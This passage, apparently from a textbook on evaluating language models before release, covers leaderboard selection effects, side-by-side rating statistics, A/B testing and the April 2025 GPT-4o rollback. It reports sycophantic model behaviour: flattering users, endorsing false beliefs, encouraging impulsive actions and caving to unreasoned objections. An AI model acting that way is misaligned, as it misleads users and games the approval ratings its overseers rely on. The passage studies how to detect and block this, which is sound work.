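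### Private testing on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by people's votes, so a reward model's mistakes can't distort its scores directly. Developers can still exploit the ranking through selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of developers test several models in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries.

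In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against the other. The researchers also entered several private variants on the real site and found that choosing among them gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

If the variants are identical, the best one scores higher only by luck. With 1,000 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of ten identical variants will score about 17 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points would require very few votes or variants that voters like to different degrees. Even a partly deserved lead misleads anyone comparing developers, because one company's best of ten appears next to another's only attempt. The winner may also lead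 because of a style that anonymous voters prefer in brief comparisons but people like less in daily use.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model it offered for download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and said it would update its own policies. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

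LMArena rejected *The Leaderboard Illusion*'s charge of unfairness, replying that all developers could submit models for testing and that one developer's choice to submit more did not mean unfair treatment of the others. This answers the complaint about access but not the statistical one, since equal access would let every developer inflate its score. The site could remove the part of that inflation due to luck by counting only votes cast after the developer has chosen a version. To avoid a repeat of the Maverick episode, it would also have to collect those votes on the exact model that users get.

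Leaderboards that rely on model judges are even easier to exploit, and giving the same useless answer to every prompt has achieved high win rates on them. Inflated rankings can also affect the instruction tuning of other models, because developers who use a highly ranked model to write training answers or judge candidates pass the style that inflated its ranking on to their own models.

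## Deciding on release: human testing and its own errors

At the end of training, the developer must decide whether to replace the current model with the chosen candidate. Human judgement is practical here because only two models remain to be compared. But people make errors that a larger sample does not remove. In April 2025, favourable user reactions helped persuade OpenAI to launch a model that it withdrew within days.

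### The checks before a launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that a new ChatGPT model went through at the time:

- Offline tests gave automatic scores for skills such as mathematics, coding and chat.
- Experienced staff talked with the model at length, which the company informally calls "vibe checks".
- Safety tests mostly measured whether a malicious user could get harmful help, and also covered sensitive topics such as suicide. The most capable models had further tests for risks such as cyberattacks, and red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour.
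- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users.

The safety tests could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress.

### Blind side-by-side ratings

Developers can also pay people to compare the new model with the old one. In a blind side-by-side test, a rater sees a prompt and two unlabeled answers in random order, then picks the better answer or calls a tie. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023) used such a test to compare ChatGPT with smaller models they had fine-tuned on its answers. They had 71 crowd workers judge answers to 255 prompts, collected three ratings per prompt, and took the majority view.

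The raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. That figure is hard to interpret without the number of ties. If 30% of the comparisons were wins and 40% were ties, counting each tie as half a win gives the imitation models a score of 50%, level with ChatGPT. If there were no ties, their score was 70%, a clear win.

The researchers left out coding and non-English prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably. That was sensible, but it means the result doesn't apply to those uses.

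*Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users judged answers more harshly when they appeared all at once than when the same answers appeared gradually, so a fair test shows both models' answers in the same way. The study also found that long waits made people less likely to keep asking questions but did not measurably change their votes. A slow model can therefore do well in side-by-side ratings and still lose users.

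### How many comparisons a small lead needs

To tell a 52% win rate from 50%, the developer needs a 95% margin of error of at most two points:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.02)² = 2,401

Even this gives only an even chance of success. If the true rate is exactly 52%, half of all such tests will measure less than that, and their intervals will include 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate *w*, the number is

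n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5) ]²

| True win rate | Judgements for an even chance | Judgements for an 80% chance | Hours for the 80% chance, at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96 | 190 | 6 |
| 55% | 384 | 780 | 26 |
| 52% | 2,401 | 4,900 | 163 |
| 51% | 9,604 | 19,600 | 653 |

These numbers hold only if the judgements are independent. Three ratings of the same pair of answers are not independent, because all three raters see the same good or bad answer. If the correlation between their verdicts is 0.3, then 2,400 ratings spread over 800 prompts give about as much information as 1,500 independent ratings. Adding prompts therefore helps more than adding raters per prompt.

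A developer may only need to know that the new model is not noticeably worse, for instance because it is cheaper to run. The rule could then require the lower end of the interval to be above 48%. This test would also need about 4,900 judgements to give an equally good model an 80% chance of passing.

### Combining a human sample with many automatic verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, which corrects a judge's win rate with a small human sample, works better when the developer also chooses how much weight the judge gets. The combined estimate is

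w = h − λ(s₁ − s₂)

Here *h* is the win rate people give on a small sample, s₁ is the win rate the judge gives on the same sample, and s₂ is the win rate the judge gives on a much larger one. The weight λ determines how much the judge's scores count.

Suppose people prefer the candidate in 52.5% of 1,000 comparisons. The judge prefers it in 57% of the same comparisons but in only 55% of 20,000 others, which suggests that the small sample favored the candidate by chance. With λ = 0.6, the estimate falls to 52.5 − 0.6 × (57 − 55) = 51.3%.

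The best weight is close to the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For two evenly matched models, this correlation is again about 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the rate at which the judge and the humans agree.

| Method | Margin of error, 80% agreement | Margin of error, 68% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Judge with λ = 1 | 2.9 points | 3.6 points |
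| Judge with λ = 2*a* − 1 | 2.5 points | 2.9 points |

Giving a weak judge full weight makes the estimate worse than ignoring the judge. With 80% agreement and the right weight, the 1,000 human judgements give about as precise an estimate as 1,500 would without the judge. The candidate's interval then runs from 48.8% to 53.8%, which passes the 48% rule but does not show an improvement. The method corrects the judge towards the human verdicts, so it keeps any mistakes people make.

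### What an A/B test adds

A live test uses real requests from people who know what they wanted, and it can be very large. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a test on one user in a thousand would include 500,000 people.

A sample that large removes almost all random error but no bias. If flattery adds three points to a model's approval rate, the expected result is three points too high whether the test has 500 users or 500,000, and the larger test makes the wrong figure look more certain. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down may also differ from the majority who never rate an answer. A week-long test cannot show what happens after a month.

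### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it tested many small changes separately, then combined them in one model.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward to reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

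The combined model's offline scores generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on tests explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time but did not measure it in any of its release checks.

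OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it went with the numbers and launched the model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

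Willison (2025), a software developer who discussed OpenAI's account on his blog, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its expert testers. OpenAI likewise called the launch "the wrong call". A vague unease is hard to weigh against thousands of ratings, but testers could turn it into a measurable result. They could write 50 prompts on which they expect the fault, then look at unlabelled pairs of answers, trying to identify the new model's answer and marking which one has the fault. If they mark the new model's answer as faulty in 35 of 50 cases, chance is an unlikely explanation, because guessing would do at least as well only about once in 300 attempts.

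### What OpenAI knows and what it believes about the cause

OpenAI's account is good evidence of its own decisions but much weaker evidence of why the model changed.

| What OpenAI reports as fact | What it offers as an explanation |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | User feedback probably amplified the shift towards agreeable answers |
| The changes had looked beneficial separately | Each may have contributed to sycophancy once combined |
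| The combined model was noticeably more sycophantic | Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check |
| Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases | OpenAI has no evidence that memory increases it broadly |

The explanation is plausible. In the invented example below, the total reward is a weighted average of the main reward and a reward based on user feedback.

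| | Main reward | User feedback | Total, feedback weighted 10% | Total, feedback weighted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Flattering answer | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Once user feedback has more than a third of the weight, training favours the flattering answer. Two changes that each raise that weight, but not past a third, could therefore do harm only when combined.

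To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to train versions with and without the thumbs reward, both alone and alongside the other changes. Its account includes no such comparison. Testing every combination of five changes takes 32 models, so developers rarely do it, but they can at least run all their behaviour tests on the model with all five changes.

OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and give hands-on testing more weight. It would sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, it had said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

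### When raters prefer the worse answer

Researchers had found the same weakness in human feedback two years earlier. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They then fitted a logistic regression on these features to predict which answer people had chosen. A single feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

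In another experiment, the user in each prompt stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

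Those workers did not hold the misconceptions, so flattery cannot explain their errors. They had no access to fact-checking tools, and the false answers were unusually persuasive because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The experiment mainly shows how badly non-experts can judge text optimised to convince them.

This can affect comparisons between models, as it did with Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models. The table gives the imitation models' accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

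| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17% | 20% |
| After imitating ChatGPT's conversations | 10% | 15% |
| After imitating answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

The broad imitation models were at most half as accurate as ChatGPT, yet raters often liked their answers as much. With more imitation data, the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Exact matching penalises chatty answers, which may explain part of the fall in accuracy, but Gudibande and colleagues found no improvement on their programming and general-knowledge tests either. GPT-4's preferences largely matched those of the crowd workers, so a developer who checked GPT-4's judgments against theirs would have found good agreement and missed the problem.

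Confident wording can hide errors even from raters looking for them. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer cautiously, normally or assertively. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

| Style of answer | Answers with errors, according to crowd workers | Answers with errors, according to the researchers |
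|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As answers became more assertive, crowd workers reported fewer errors, while the researchers found more. The researchers' sample had only about 60 answers per style, so their figures are imprecise, but the gap between them and the crowd workers is large. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68), although this may be because good answers seem more assertive.

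Developers can reduce this problem by paying knowledgeable people to check facts against sources. A different group should give the overall ratings, because Hosking and colleagues found that looking for particular errors changed how people rated the whole answer.

### Approval now and benefit later

Even accurate ratings of how much people like personal advice may be a poor guide to whether it helps them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one of their three experiments, which had 2,405 participants in total, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a more balanced model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and about 10% lower on willingness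 to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers more highly, by 9% according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. A release test based on the answer ratings would have favoured the sycophantic model.

The effects over several weeks look smaller. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or no model, for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic model found it more helpful than users of the neutral model found theirs. They were less satisfied with real social contact (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral group), but spent no less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three models, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood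 them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging model more often cited objective advice.

Thumbs ratings in ordinary use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs or make value-laden decisions for them. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The share was below average where users appeared to have already acted on the model's advice or adopted its value judgements in ways that did not reflect their own values. These are different conversations, so they don't show individual users changing their minds, but they suggest that approval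 can fade once users experience the consequences.

The wording of the question also affects which answers raters choose. In a study of 200 people reported in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), those asked which answer they preferred chose answers designed to encourage independent thought 46% of the time, compared with 53% for those asked to choose as if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues from such conflicts that training should account for long-term well-being, which is much harder to measure than clicks.

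### Why users' choices still matter

Human testing covers more uses at once than any other measure. Users know what they meant by a request, and their choices reflect qualities that nobody thought to test. In Hosking and colleagues' data, six of ten types of error lowered the overall ratings, and the other four were too rare to show an effect. More than 97% of the time, raters also gave a lower score to an answer written for a different prompt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people usually preferred well-explained true answers to persuasive false ones.

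Overruling people also risks paternalism. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that its ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to the model, and someone who asks for comfort may not want a debate. A developer who rejects every answer that people like too much would replace those people's judgement with that of a few employees.

The GPT-4o case partly supports this view, since user feedback helped OpenAI recognise the fault within two days of the full launch. Users' choices are therefore good evidence of general usefulness, and the developer should keep using them. But the developer also needs separate tests for factual errors, flattery and harm, and a high approval rate should not make up for failing any of them.

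### Testing for sycophancy

A sycophancy test has to specify which behaviour it measures. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy and notes that existing research does not test how people perceive the answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it narrowly as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief. This separates sycophancy from ignorance, because an ignorant model makes the same mistake even when the prompt does not reveal the belief.

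Developers can combine several tests:

- Ask a question with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. In Sharma, Tong and colleagues' tests, such a suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27%.
- Object to a correct answer without giving a reason. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- Request feedback on the same text, presented once as the user's own work and once as someone else's.
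- Describe a conflict in which most people think the user is in the wrong, and count how often the model takes the user's side.

These tests need far fewer prompts than measuring a close win rate. If the old model sides with the user on 20% of 500 prompts and the new one on 30%, the difference is about 3.7 standard errors. The tests remain relevant to current recipes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 open checkpoints and found that giving in to objections was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one.

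### A release checklist

The developer should set the limits before seeing the results and run every check on the exact model that users will get. The numerical limits below are examples, and a medical product would need stricter ones.

| Check | Result that blocks the launch |
|---|---|
| Safety tests and red teaming | The model exceeds a limit on serious harm, whatever its other scores |
| Held-out tests of important skills | A loss larger than the limit set in advance, or too few questions to rule one out |
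| Fact-checking by knowledgeable people | Clearly more factual errors than the current model |
| Sycophancy tests | The model endorses false beliefs or harmful plans clearly more often than the current one |
| Blind side-by-side ratings | The lower end of the 95% interval is below 48% |
| Expert testing | A serious concern that nobody has investigated, or that a follow-up test confirms |
| A/B test | A clear rise in complaints or harmful conversations; good ratings do not cancel a failure elsewhere |
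| Monitoring and rollback | Nobody is watching for problems after launch, or the team cannot quickly restore the old model |
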